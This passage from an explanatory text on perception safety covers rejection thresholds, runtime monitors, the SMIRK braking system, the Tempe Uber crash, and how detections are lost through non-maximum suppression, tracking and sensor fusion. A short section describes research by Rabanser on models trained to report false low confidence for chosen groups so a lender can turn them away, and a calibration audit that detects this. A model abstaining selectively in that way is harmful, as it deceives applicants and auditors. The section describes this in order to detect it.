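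Guerin and colleagues tested two simple monitors on CIFAR-10 images, some of which they had brightened or darkened. One monitor used image features from an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress and rebuild images, and the other used features from the classifier itself. They also tested a monitor on a simulated car with a pedestrian detector. The last two columns below follow from their results.

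| Monitor | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost | Errors rejected | Correct outputs rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, autoencoder features | 0.184 | 0.140 | 0.304 | 57% | 45% |
| CIFAR-10, classifier features | 0.074 | 0.251 | 0.154 | 23% | 23% |
| Pedestrian detector, by image | 0.187 | 0.060 | 0.065 | 76% | 9% |

The monitor with classifier features rejected the same share of correct answers as wrong ones, so it did no better than rejecting images at random. Guerin and colleagues built the monitors as demonstrations and did not try to design the best possible ones.

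The pedestrian monitor did much worse when judged by what happened to the car than it did on the measures in the table. In each of 53 simulated runs, a pedestrian stepped out from between parked cars while a fault such as smoke or sun glare degraded the camera image. An alert from the monitor stopped the car for the rest of the run. Without the monitor, 15% of the runs ended in a collision. The monitor prevented half of these collisions, but it also cut the time the car spent moving by 80%. Each run lasted 220 images, and one early false alarm could keep the car stopped for most of them. A car that could start again after a false alarm would lose less time.

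In another test, the monitor checked possible emergency landing sites for a drone. Rejecting a good site could make the drone less safe, because there might not be another. The safety gain could therefore be negative, which a count of missed errors would not show.

Later work has taken up the three measures. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) uses them to compare monitors for a driving system. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2024), a survey, describes how simulations can replay the same scenario with and without a monitor to find unnecessary interventions. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) combined three kinds of monitor for an aircraft that uses a camera to land. Together, the monitors rejected about half of the inputs that led to errors, at an availability cost of about 0.3. The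 detector made errors on roughly 20% of images. If the availability cost is the share of all images that were rejected even though the detector handled them correctly, the monitors rejected more than a third of the correctly handled images.

### SMIRK: when a rejection means no braking

SMIRK is an open-source emergency braking system that runs only in a simulator. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) presents its safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system is safe enough for a defined use. That use covers only a country road in clear daylight with at most one pedestrian.

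SMIRK brakes only after several checks. When the radar finds an object that the car would hit within four seconds, a detector looks for a pedestrian in the camera image. If it finds one, an autoencoder compresses and rebuilds the image. The autoencoder learned from the training images, so it should rebuild similar images well and unfamiliar ones badly. If the rebuilt image differs too much from the original, SMIRK rejects the detection and does not brake.

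Borg and colleagues added this monitor to prevent braking for objects that are not pedestrians. They judged that a driver could usually brake if SMIRK missed a pedestrian, but could do almost nothing if it braked without reason. The detector alone produced too many false positives to meet their limit. They tested it with and without the monitor on 208,884 images that played no part in its development:

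| Measure | Detector alone | With monitor | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| False positives per image, within 80 m | 0.21% | 0.015% | 0.1% |
| Missed pedestrians, within 50 m | 0.18% | 3.2% | 7% |
| Five-image sequences with at least two misses, within 80 m | 0.13% | 2.3% | 3% |

The monitor brought false positives within the limit, but misses within 50 m rose from 165 to 2,927. Within 80 m, it removed 307 false positives and 2,762 correct detections, a ratio of about one to nine. SMIRK still passed all three tests. The last result is less certain because the written requirement allows two or more misses in only 1% of sequences, while the test allowed them in 3%.

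All 2,762 rejected detections were within 50 m, where the false-rejection rate was 3.2%. On an earlier test set with different simulated people, the same monitor rejected 20 of 57,877 correct detections at that distance, or 0.03%, so changing the people made the rate about 90 times higher.

The false rejections were also very uneven. The monitor rejected 2,546 correct detections of the male pedestrian, 203 of the child and 13 of the woman. The test set had only one simulated figure of each kind, and the man was a construction worker. His clothes may have caused many of the rejections, because the autoencoder was trained on people in casual and business dress, but the counts aren't enough to confirm this or to conclude that the monitor rejects men in general.

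A single false rejection could be serious on the road, because SMIRK keeps rejecting an object once it has rejected it. No false rejection occurred in 25 simulated drives towards a pedestrian, four of them with the construction worker. SMIRK braked as soon as it could in every drive and avoided a collision in all but two, where the pedestrian started only 15 or 20 m away. But 25 drives are too few to rule out a failure that occurs in a few per cent of encounters.

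### Abstention on purpose

False rejections can also be deliberate. Rabanser shows that an organisation can train a model to report low confidence for chosen kinds of input while its accuracy stays high. A lender could use this to turn away applicants from a particular group and blame the model's uncertainty. The usual error measures would not expose this, because the predictions would still be accurate.

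Rabanser's defence begins with a calibration audit. If a model reports 60% confidence for a group of applicants but is right about 95% of them, its confidence is too low. The audit uses a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method that lets the lender prove facts about its model without revealing the model. Poor calibration can be an honest mistake, so the audit can't establish intent. The audit needs reference data that includes the affected applicants, since a model that is underconfident only about them would otherwise appear well calibrated.

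## When is it dangerous to withhold a correct but uncertain answer?

Chow's rule assigns every rejection the same penalty, r. That suits a machine that reads printed characters and sends each rejected one to the same clerk. But a car that can't classify an object may be parked at a depot, driving in traffic or standing on a railway crossing, and the harm from not answering is very different in each place.

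### Costs that depend on the situation

Write s for the situation, e(s) for the cost of an error in it and r(s) for the cost of a rejection. Chow's argument compares expected losses for one input at a time, so it still holds when the costs change from one input to the next. The model should answer only if

p_max ≥ 1 − r(s)/e(s).

Suppose a rejection makes the car stay where it is until a person has checked the object, and the penalty for an error is 100 everywhere. The table below shows the thresholds for three invented rejection penalties. The last two columns are for an answer with a probability of 0.70.

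| Where the car is | r(s) | Threshold | Expected loss from answering | Loss from rejecting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parked at a depot | 5 | 0.95 | 30 | 5 |
| In a live traffic lane | 40 | 0.60 | 30 | 40 |
| On a railway crossing | 60 | 0.40 | 30 | 60 |

On the crossing, the threshold is below 0.5, so a two-class model should never reject there. If engineers had tuned the model at the depot and left the threshold at 0.95, it would withhold an answer there that had a 0.90 probability of being correct, at a loss of 60 instead of 10.

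A dangerous place doesn't always need a lower threshold, because an error may also be worse there. If e(s) rises from its depot value to 200 on the crossing, the threshold there becomes 1 − 60/200 = 0.70.

Much of the theory excludes cases like the railway crossing by assumption. Franc and colleagues use a single reject loss for all inputs in their cost-based model. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) assumes that the loss from a rejection is less than half the loss from an error. *Theoretically Grounded Loss Functions and Algorithms for Score-Based Multi-Class Abstention* (2023) gives the usual reason, which is that abstaining typically does less harm than a wrong answer. If a pharmacy's spoken-dialogue system misunderstands a caller, the pharmacy may ship the wrong medication, but if the system abstains, it only has to transfer the caller to a human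 operator. The caller can wait for the operator, but a car in a live lane often can't wait.

*Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (Cheng, Cao and colleagues, 2023) gives each input x its own rejection cost c(x), so the threshold in Chow's rule becomes 1 − c(x) when an error costs 1. The paper extends this idea to models that predict a number, such as the distance to an object. If the loss is the squared error, it is best to reject when the variance of the true value exceeds c(x). A distance with a standard deviation of 3 metres has a variance of 9, so the model should reject it if c(x) is 4 and report it if c(x) is 25. The rejection cost can also rise with the workload of the people who handle rejected cases.

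Researchers disagree about whether anyone can supply these costs. Cheng and colleagues consider a cost easier to provide than a target rejection rate. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) describes the cost as context-dependent and difficult to determine. Kassem Sbeyti, Karg and colleagues (2024), in *Cost-Sensitive Uncertainty-Based Failure Recognition for Object Detection*, think the same about the costs of missed and false detections, so they set budgets instead. For example, an engineer might require the system to keep 95% of correct detections, and the method then removes as many false ones as it can. Such a budget treats all correct detections alike, so the lost 5% could include people in front of the car as well as people on the pavement.

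*Confidence-Gated Robot Autonomy* (2026) shows how far the best threshold can move when only the penalties for errors and deferrals change. The robot acts on a prediction if its uncertainty is below the threshold and otherwise defers to a fallback. When the penalty for an error was small relative to the penalty for a deferral, the best threshold was 1.0, which accepted every prediction. When the error penalty was 20 times the deferral penalty, the best threshold was 0.236, and the robot deferred often. The calculation uses a fixed deferral penalty and leaves out failures of the fallback, which would raise that penalty. For example, if using a fallback carries a penalty of 5 and a 10% chance of a further loss of 100, the expected penalty for deferring is 5 + 0.1 × 100 = 15. If the error penalty is 100, including fallback failures lowers the minimum confidence needed to act from 0.95 to 0.85.

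A model often has no information about the situation in which its output will be used. A car's detector receives a camera image, while the information that the car is on a railway crossing is in the map and the planning software. A threshold inside the detector must therefore be the same in every situation. Engineers can avoid this by having the detector output its probability, so that a component with information about the situation can apply the threshold.

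Confidence is also a poor guide to danger. In *Safe Multi-Robot Coordination via VLM-LLM Reasoning and Reachability Analysis* (2026), the lowest detection confidence in a decision cycle explained 9.1% of the variation in that cycle's risk score, while the distance to the nearest obstacle explained 36.8%. The system kept 89 detections that had no usable confidence value and treated them as maximally uncertain, because discarding them would have removed real obstacles. *Task-Aware Risk Estimation of Perception Failures for Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) judges a perception fault by estimating the probability that the plausible scene, given the fault, is riskier than the scene the car perceives. Missing a pedestrian in the car's path would raise that probability much more than missing one walking away from the road.

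### When no answer means "do not brake"

Chow's rule treats rejection as a third option with its own consequences, but an emergency braking system can only brake or not brake. If its detector withholds an uncertain detection of a pedestrian, the car keeps going, as it would if the detector had found the road empty.

Let p be the probability that a pedestrian is in the car's path. Braking for nobody costs C_false, failing to brake for a pedestrian costs C_miss, and the two correct decisions cost nothing. Then

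expected loss from braking = (1 − p) × C_false

expected loss from not braking = p × C_miss

Braking is better when (1 − p) × C_false < p × C_miss. Adding p × C_false to both sides gives C_false < p × (C_false + C_miss), so the car should brake when

p > C_false ÷ (C_false + C_miss).

If the loss is 1 for a false alarm and 50 for a miss, the car should brake whenever the probability p that a pedestrian is present is above 1/51, or about 2%. If the detector assigns a detection p = 0.3 but reports only those that score at least 0.5, the car doesn't brake, and the expected loss is 0.3 × 50 = 15. Braking would have had an expected loss of 0.7 × 1 = 0.7, even though seven out of ten such detections are false.

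The formula also works in reverse, giving how bad a miss must be relative to a false alarm to justify a given threshold. A threshold of 0.5 is right only if the two are equally bad. The standard software for YOLOv8, a widely used detector, defaults to 0.25, which would be right if a miss were three times as bad as a false alarm.

*Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (Taylor, Picón and Dhakal, 2026) derives the same rule for deciding which boxes a detector should keep. The detector keeps a box if p ≥ 1/(1 + λ), where λ is the number of false alarms a user would accept to avoid one missed object. With λ = 50, the threshold is again 1/51.

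This rule works only if p is well calibrated, so Taylor and colleagues train a second model to turn the detector's outputs into calibrated probabilities. On road images similar to its training data, those probabilities were very accurate, but in fog they were too low. The cut-off for λ = 10 is 9.1%, and 17% of the boxes in fog with a stated probability near that value were real objects. Dropping such a box has an expected loss of 10 × 0.17 = 1.7, while keeping it has an expected loss of 0.83, so the rule discarded boxes that it should have kept.

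Withholding a detection can be justified when its stated probability is too high. If only 1% of the detections with a stated probability of 0.3 are real, the expected loss is 0.99 for braking and 0.5 for not braking. Miscalibrated scores can also make a classifier abstain more often than is optimal, as they did for most rejection costs in an example in *Analysis and Comparison of Classification Metrics* (2022).

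Lowering the threshold helps only with objects that have a score. Taylor and colleagues found that 11–18% of objects had no matching detection even at a threshold of 0.001.

### What false alarms cost

At a probability of 1/51, the car would brake 50 times with no pedestrian there for every time it braked for a real one. With that many false alarms, whether braking is the right choice depends heavily on the assumption that each one has a loss of only 1. A car that brakes hard when the road ahead is clear may be hit from behind. Drivers who hear many false warnings may stop reacting to real ones, and some may switch the system off.

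A larger loss for false alarms raises the threshold, but the loss must be much larger to change the decision at p = 0.3. If a false alarm has a loss of 10, the threshold is 10/60, or about 17%, and braking has an expected loss of 7, compared with 15 for staying silent. Staying silent becomes the better choice only if the loss from a false alarm exceeds about 21, which would make a miss less than two and a half times as bad as a false alarm.

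Alarm fatigue and switched-off systems are harder to include, because the harm comes later, when a correct warning is ignored or never given. Suppose a lower threshold leads 10% of drivers to switch the system off. The system then has to prevent about 11% more collisions per remaining car to prevent as many in total as before. A fixed C_false leaves this out, since the harm from one more false alarm depends on how many the driver has already had.

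Limiting misses can also produce very many false detections. Taylor and colleagues first tried a method that sets a separate threshold for each weather condition, so that the detector misses no more than 20% of objects in an average image. This led to between 1.6 and 6.2 false detections per image in fog, rain, sand and snow, and between 43 and 117 at night. Not every false detection would make the car brake, because many would lie outside its path and software that compares successive images could remove others. Still, no car could brake for all of them. Taylor and colleagues were still planning to compare their own rule with this method on separate test data.

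A filter's value depends on how many correct detections it removes along with the false ones. Kassem Sbeyti and colleagues work out when a detector can discard uncertain detections without lowering its F1 score, which counts missed and false detections equally. If a detector has 900 correct detections, 100 false ones and 100 missed objects, even a filter that removes every false detection can remove at most 81 correct ones without lowering F1. If a miss is 50 times as harmful as a false detection, the filter can remove at most two correct detections without doing more harm than good.

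The same calculation can favour a filter when false alarms are the more serious error. SMIRK's monitor removed about nine correct detections for each false positive it removed. Counted by image, that is worthwhile only if a false positive is more than about nine times as bad as a miss. SMIRK's designers considered unnecessary braking the worse error.

### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a modified Volvo controlled by Uber's developmental driving system, with one operator on board to supervise. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) gives the probable cause as the operator's failure to monitor the road and the system because she was distracted by her phone.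 It lists Uber's inadequate assessment of safety risks among the contributing factors.

The sensors had detected the woman in good time. The table shows how the software interpreted the detections.

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Not moving |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Not moving |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the left of the car |
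| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and unknown | Switches between not moving and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Not moving |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Not moving, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

Accounts of the crash differ on whether the software ever recognised her as a pedestrian. Molloy and McDermid say it identified the pedestrian 1.2 seconds before impact. According to the NTSB, the software never classified her as a pedestrian, and at 1.2 seconds it recognised an imminent collision with an object that it classified as a bicycle.

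A later simulation may have added to the confusion. NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, a factual report from the same investigation, describes how Uber replayed the sensor data through newer software. Uber said this version would have classified the pedestrian correctly 4.5 seconds before impact and started braking more than 4 seconds before it. The report also lists the first classification as "vehicle" in its timeline but "other" in its text.

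The software predicted an object's movement from its earlier positions and a typical goal for its class, such as following the lane for a vehicle. The changing classifications did so much damage because the software stopped using the earlier positions whenever the class changed. It then treated her as stationary, or assumed from the new class that she would travel along the lane. An unknown object had no goal, and the software ignored it unless it was directly in the car's path. By 2.5 seconds before impact, the sensors had followed her for about three seconds as she walked towards the car's lane, but the software was not using most of those positions.

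Classifying her correctly might not have been enough either. The software didn't account for people crossing outside a crosswalk, so it could predict her path only if it kept classifying her as a pedestrian long enough to use her observed speed.

The uncertainty was about what the object was, but the car only needed to predict that something would be in its way to brake. At 3.9 seconds before impact, it was travelling at 72 km/h and was about 74 metres from the point of collision. A car at that speed needs roughly 42 metres to stop within the system's own braking limits.

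When the software did predict a collision, a second mechanism delayed its response. Uber defined an emergency as needing to brake harder than 7 m/s², or to increase the braking faster than 5 m/s³, to avoid a collision. In an emergency, the system suppressed its planned braking for one second, which Uber called action suppression. During that second, the system checked the hazard and looked for another path, and the operator could take over. Uber told the investigators it was concerned that false alarms could cause unnecessary extreme manoeuvres.

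If the danger remained after one second, the system braked as hard as its limits allowed, but only if that would prevent the collision. Otherwise it sounded an alert and began to slow down gradually. In Tempe, the suppression ended 0.2 seconds before impact. The system had given no alert when the suppression began, so the operator, who was supposed to act as the fallback, received no warning until it ended. She took the steering wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit the woman at 63 km/h.

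The braking rule still favours braking for a probable pedestrian when a collision is unavoidable. Suppose a full-speed impact does 50 units of harm and a slower one does 30, so that braking reduces the harm by 20. The car should then brake if (1 − p) × 1 < p × 20, which means p > 1/21, or about 5%. This threshold is higher than the 2% for an avoidable collision, but a probable pedestrian still exceeds it. The NTSB accepted that briefly suppressing a planned manoeuvre may be technically reasonable in a developmental system. It criticised the system for also not braking to reduce the severity of a crash, which increased the risk of testing on public roads.

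In this crash, the discarded positions probably mattered more than the one-second delay. A rough calculation from the recorded speeds suggests that braking at 1.2 seconds, within the system's limits, would have reduced the impact speed only to about 50–55 km/h. Volvo's own emergency braking could have done more, but Uber's system switched it off in autonomous mode, partly because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies. When Volvo simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement, its system began braking 1.4 seconds before impact and avoided a collision in 17, because the slower car gave her time to cross. In the other three, the impact speed was below 16 km/h. The simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly.

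Uber's records are only weak evidence about the harm from false alarms. Its test cars had 37 other crashes and incidents in autonomous mode between September 2016 and March 2018, and in 25 of them another vehicle rear-ended the test car. The NTSB doesn't say whether false braking caused any of these.

After the crash, Uber removed action suppression, allowed braking to reduce the severity of a collision, and kept an object's earlier positions when its class changed. It told the investigators that false alarms had not increased. The company was then testing only on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, at up to 40 km/h, so the result may not hold on faster roads.

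### Braking without a classification

Engineers can limit false alarms without waiting for a reliable classification. *Corridor-Based Monitoring and Emergency Braking Decision for Automated Vehicle Safety* (Pan, Nenchev and colleagues, 2026) describes a separate braking system with its own lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light. The system calculates the area the car's body will sweep through on its planned path and ignores everything outside it. This prevents many false alarms, such as those caused by parked cars beside a bend.

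Inside that area, an object's position alone can trigger braking, before the system can reliably estimate how fast the object is moving. The object normally has to appear in several consecutive scans, so that one noisy measurement doesn't stop the car, but the system brakes immediately if the object is already close and blocks enough of the path. A second test predicts from the object's movement whether it will still be in the way when the car arrives, and that prediction also has to persist over several scans. Uber's system waited one second after recognising an emergency, however close the object was. The system that Pan and colleagues propose starts confirming the danger from the first scans and shortens the wait as the danger grows. They tested the braking decisions only in simulation, so how often the system would brake unnecessarily in city traffic is still unknown.

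## How do detections disappear inside a perception pipeline?

The braking rule needs a probability for every possible pedestrian, but a car's planning software receives only the detections that survive several stages of processing. Suppose a woman stands at the kerb, partly behind a man, and both are about to cross in front of an automated car. The software can lose her at any of these stages:

| Stage | What it does | How it can lose her |
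|---|---|---|
| Detector | Draws candidate boxes and scores them | No box fits her, or the ones that do score low |
| Score threshold | Deletes boxes with low scores | Her best score is below the threshold |
| Non-maximum suppression | Deletes boxes that overlap a higher-scoring one | Her box overlaps the man's |
| Tracker | Links detections from successive images | The detector finds her in too few images |
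| Sensor fusion | Combines camera, radar and lidar | A second sensor does not confirm her |
| Relevance filter | Deletes objects that seem not to matter | The radar measures her as stationary |

The order varies, and some systems combine the sensors before tracking.

### Losses inside the detector

In *What's in the Black Box?*, Miller, Moghadam and colleagues (2022) examined the intermediate results of two detectors, Faster R-CNN and RetinaNet, to find where each lost the objects it missed. On COCO, a standard collection of everyday photographs, Faster R-CNN missed 28.8% of the objects and RetinaNet 32.7%. A box counted as fitting an object if its intersection over union (IoU) with the hand-drawn box was at least 0.5. IoU is the area two boxes share divided by the total area they cover.

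| Where the detector lost the object | Faster R-CNN | RetinaNet |
|---|---|---|
| No candidate box fitted it | 20.0% | 5.9% |
| A candidate fitted until the detector adjusted it | 2.5% | 0.1% |
| Boxes fitted, but none scored 0.3 or more for any class | 58.2% | 77.9% |
| A fitting box reached 0.3 only for a wrong class | 12.2% | 9.5% |
| Non-maximum suppression deleted a correct detection | 7.1% | 6.6% |

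In most misses, then, the detector had a box in the right place and scored it below the threshold. A lower threshold would recover some of these objects, but the counts don't show how many, because scores of 0.29 and 0.001 fall in the same row.

The share of misses from each cause also depends on the images. On pictures from robots exploring underground, low scores caused 83% of Faster R-CNN's misses and 95% of RetinaNet's. On pictures of objects that a person rotated in front of a humanoid robot, the most common cause was assigning the wrong class. An engineer therefore can't assume that a car's detector loses pedestrians at the same stages as it loses objects in a public test set.

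### Non-maximum suppression

For an image of 640 by 480 pixels, RetinaNet scores 163,206 boxes, and many of them fit the same object. Non-maximum suppression (NMS) removes the duplicates. For each class, it works as follows:

1. Delete every box that scores below the threshold.
2. Sort the remaining boxes from highest to lowest score.
3. Move the first box to the output list.
4. Delete every remaining box whose IoU with that box exceeds a set limit, typically 0.5.
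5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until no boxes remain.

Suppose the man's box is 40 pixels wide and 120 high, with a score of 0.92. The woman's box is the same size, lies 10 pixels to the right and has a score of 0.88. The boxes share 30 × 120 = 3,600 square pixels. Each covers 4,800, so together they cover 4,800 + 4,800 − 3,600 = 6,000. Their IoU is 3,600/6,000 = 0.6, which is above 0.5, so step 4 deletes the woman's box.

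When a man and a woman stand close together, non-maximum suppression (NMS) may remove the woman's box because it overlaps a higher-scoring box around the man. NMS can't distinguish a second box around the man from a box around a second person. It uses scores only to choose which of two overlapping boxes to keep, so it can remove the woman's box even if her score is high. Lowering the score threshold wouldn't restore her box, because NMS removed it for overlapping, not for a low score.

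For two boxes of equal size side by side, with width w and offset d,

IoU = (w − d)/(w + d).

With an overlap limit of 0.5, NMS deletes one of the two detections if they are offset by less than a third of the box width, or about 13 pixels here. With a limit of 0.7, it deletes one only if the offset is less than about 7 pixels, so it would keep both people.

Deleting her box may do no harm while the two stay together, because the car still has the man's box in almost the same place. The deletion matters if he waits and she steps out. If 40 pixels correspond to about 60 cm, NMS keeps her box once she has moved only about 5 cm sideways relative to him. But the tracker then treats her as a new object, which it usually has to confirm before reporting.

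### What happens in crowds

*CrowdHuman* (Shao, Zhao and colleagues, 2018) tests detectors on crowds, using web photographs with an average of 22.6 people each. An average image has 2.4 pairs of people whose boxes have an IoU above 0.5. NMS at that threshold could delete about one person in ten, even if the boxes were drawn perfectly. CityPersons, recorded from a car driving through cities, has 0.32 such pairs among 6.5 people per image, so NMS could delete about one person in twenty there.

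*Detection in Crowded Scenes* (Chu, Zheng and colleagues, 2020) reports results for one detector on CrowdHuman with different NMS limits. It gives average precision (AP), which rises when the detector finds more people or makes fewer false detections, and a miss rate averaged over score thresholds that allow between 0.01 and 1 false positives per image.

| NMS limit | AP | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|
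| 0.3 | 72.3% | 48.5% |
| 0.4 | 80.7% | 44.6% |
| 0.5 | 85.8% | 42.9% |
| 0.6 | 88.1% | 45.4% |
| 0.7 | 87.1% | 56.5% |
| 0.8 | 82.8% | 68.5% |

The miss rate rises when NMS deletes fewer boxes because a higher overlap limit leaves more duplicates, which count as false positives. Keeping false positives within the allowed number then requires a stricter score threshold, which also removes correct detections of people.

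With an NMS overlap limit of 0.5 and a score threshold of 0.7, the detector found 85.0% of the people who stood apart but only 64.9% of those whose box overlapped someone else's by more than 0.5. NMS probably didn't cause the whole difference, since a half-hidden person is also harder to recognise.

Soft-NMS lowers the score of an overlapping box instead of deleting it. One version multiplies the score by 1 − IoU, so the woman's score would fall from 0.88 to 0.88 × 0.4 = 0.35. In the CrowdHuman test, Soft-NMS raised AP to 88.2% and left the miss rate at 42.9%. But at the score threshold of 0.7, it found the same number of people as ordinary NMS, 80,385 out of 99,481. A threshold that high deletes most of the boxes whose scores Soft-NMS has lowered, so the woman's box would still be lost, at the thresholding step instead of during NMS.

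Chu and colleagues' detector predicts up to two people from each candidate region, and its version of NMS never uses one box to remove another from the same region. It reached an AP of 90.7% and a miss rate of 41.4%, and found 74.6% of the crowded people. On CityPersons it found 96 of the 108 crowded pedestrians, while the original detector found 64. Two earlier methods that use a trained network to remove duplicates found about 73% of the crowded people in CrowdHuman, but they produced so many false positives that AP fell by four to five points.

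The deleted boxes can be useful. In *Choosing Supervised Post-Processing for Frozen Person Detectors*, Zhou and Jia (2026) left a Faster R-CNN detector unchanged and trained a small classifier to rescore up to 1,000 of its candidate boxes per image before NMS. On 319 CrowdHuman images with 7,246 annotated people, the detector's default output contained 5,684 of them and the rescored output contained 6,004, with about the same number of unmatched boxes. Merging overlapping boxes and retuning the threshold, without the classifier, gave 5,848, about half of that gain.

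Rescoring found 430 people that the default output missed, but it also missed 110 that the default output had found. A rival rescoring method found 6,002 people, almost the same total, yet each method found about 150 people that the other missed. An update to the post-processing can improve a detector's score and still remove the detection of a particular pedestrian, so engineers need to compare the individual people found before and after the update.

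Overlap should matter less for lidar detectors, which place boxes on a map of the ground, where two people can't stand in the same spot. Two boxes 0.7 metres wide reach an IoU of 0.3 only if their centres are within about 38 cm. Upganlawar (2026), in *Coordinate Frame Recovery, Per Class NMS and Null Return Modelling*, reports that raising the IoU limit for pedestrians from 0.3 to 0.7 in a competition entry increased the mean AP of three classes from 0.075 to 0.430. The pedestrian limit alone can't explain this increase, because pedestrian AP would have had to rise by more than 1, its maximum. In a later test, going back to 0.3 removed 2,039 of 11,522 predictions but lowered pedestrian AP by only 0.003.

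### Detectors that avoid the step

End-to-end detectors learn to produce one box per object. During training, the software matches each annotated object with one prediction and treats the rest as background, so the network learns to give duplicates low scores. Many of these detectors have a fixed number of queries, which are slots that can each report one object.

*Ultralytics YOLO26* (Jocher, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector with two output branches. The default branch reports at most 300 objects and doesn't use NMS. The other branch does, and the developers say it is typically slightly more accurate. Some devices don't support an operation that the default branch needs, so the export software automatically switches to the NMS branch for them. Engineers who chose the detector to avoid NMS could therefore still end up with NMS in the car, so they should test the exported model.

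*CrowdQuery* (Dähling, Krebs and Zöllner, 2025) compares query-based detectors with Chu and colleagues' detector on CrowdHuman and on STCrowd, a set of street scenes with many pedestrians. The CrowdQuery method adds an estimate of how densely people stand in each part of the image. The table shows it combined with DDQ, an existing query-based detector.

| Detector | How it removes duplicates | STCrowd: AP / miss rate | CrowdHuman: AP / miss rate |
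|---|---|---|---|
| Chu and colleagues | NMS, but not within a region | 89.6% / 30.7% | 90.7% / 41.4% |
| Iter-Def-DETR | Learned in training | 90.5% / 37.7% | 92.1% / 41.5% |
| DDQ | Learned, plus NMS inside the network | 90.0% / 38.5% | 93.8% / 39.7% |
| CrowdQuery with DDQ | As DDQ | 92.3% / 31.4% | 94.0% / 39.0% |

On STCrowd, the query-based detectors had higher AP but missed more people when false positives had to be rare. On CrowdHuman, DDQ and CrowdQuery were better on both measures, though they still use NMS internally to thin out their queries.

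Adding ordinary NMS to an end-to-end detector changes its accuracy little. *Order Matters* (2026) reports that on CrowdHuman it lowered AP by 0.1 to 0.3 points at an overlap threshold of 0.7 and typically raised it by 0.1 to 0.2 points at thresholds of 0.8 and 0.9. The higher thresholds remove a few leftover duplicates without deleting many correct detections.

*Ultralytics YOLO Evolution* (2025) cautions that severe occlusion, the limited number of queries and competition between queries remain problems without NMS. Misses may also become harder to diagnose. With ordinary NMS, an engineer can log the woman's box, her score and the box that displaced hers. If an end-to-end detector treats her as a duplicate of the man, the only trace may be a low score, which a failure to recognise her would also produce.

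### Confirming and deleting tracks

A tracker links detections from successive images into a track, with an estimated position and speed. Because detectors produce occasional false boxes, trackers commonly hold a new track back until it has collected enough detections, or hits. Suppose the rule is three hits in five images, and the detector finds the woman in each image with probability 0.6, independently of the others. The probability of fewer than three hits is

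0.4⁵ + 5 × 0.6 × 0.4⁴ + 10 × 0.6² × 0.4³ = 0.010 + 0.077 + 0.230 ≈ 0.32

where the three terms are the probabilities of zero, one and two hits. So 32% of such pedestrians are still unconfirmed after five images, even though the detector misses only 1% of them in all five.

With a detection probability of 0.9 per image, the unconfirmed share falls to 0.9%. Requiring only two hits also reduces it, from 32% to 8.7% at a detection probability of 0.6. But if a reflection produces a false box at one spot in 10% of images, requiring only two hits raises the chance of confirming that box within five images from 0.9% to 8.1%.

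Once a track is confirmed, the tracker can carry it across short gaps by predicting where the object will be next. It deletes the track after a set number of consecutive misses. If the limit is three and the detector finds the object in each image with probability 0.6, the chance that it misses the object in all three images of any given run is 0.4³ = 6.4%. With a higher limit, the tracker drops fewer people who are still there, but the car reacts for longer to people who have left or were never there.

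These calculations assume that each image gives an independent chance of detecting the woman, which is often wrong. If a van hides her for a second and the camera takes ten images a second, the detector misses her ten times in a row and the tracker deletes her track. When she reappears, the tracker needs at least three new detections to track her again, and a car at 50 km/h travels about four metres in that time.

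According to *Vehicular Multi-object Tracking with Persistent Detector Failures* (2019), a tracker can't fix a detector's misses, but engineers can characterise those misses so that the tracker handles a known object correctly while the detector misses it. This doesn't help with a person the detector has never found.

Deleting a person's track also discards their earlier positions, much as Uber's software did in Tempe. A Cruise automated taxi lost track of a pedestrian in a 2023 crash in San Francisco.

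### Combining sensors

Molloy and McDermid explain that manufacturers combine cameras, radar and lidar because a single sensor can hardly interpret a complex scene accurately. Whether this reduces misses depends on the rule for combining the sensors' outputs. Suppose each sensor misses 5% of pedestrians, raises a false alarm in 2% of empty scenes, and makes errors independently of the others.

If the car accepts only objects that both sensors report, it finds 0.95 × 0.95 = 90.25% of pedestrians and misses 9.75%. If it accepts objects that either sensor reports, it misses 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25%.

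| Rule | Missed pedestrians | False alarms in empty scenes |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor alone | 5% | 2% |
| Both must agree | 9.75% | 0.04% |
| Either is enough | 0.25% | 3.96% |
| Two out of three | 0.73% | 0.12% |

Adding a second sensor and requiring both to agree therefore almost doubles the misses. SMIRK follows this rule, braking only when both radar and camera detect something. A two-out-of-three rule improves on a single sensor in both columns, but it requires a third sensor.

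The 0.25% is optimistic because sensors often fail for the same reason. A parked van can hide the woman from the camera, the radar and the lidar at once, and heavy rain degrades both camera and lidar. Two detectors trained on similar scenes may also both fail on an unusual posture. Suppose that in 2% of encounters something hides the pedestrian from both sensors, and that their other misses are independent. Each sensor still misses 5% overall, so it misses about 3.06% of the pedestrians who are not hidden. Both sensors then miss

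0.02 + 0.98 × 0.0306² ≈ 2.1%

of all pedestrians, more than eight times the figure for independent errors. Requiring agreement looks slightly better than before, with 5% + 5% − 2.1% = 7.9% missed, because more of the two sensors' misses now fall on the same people.

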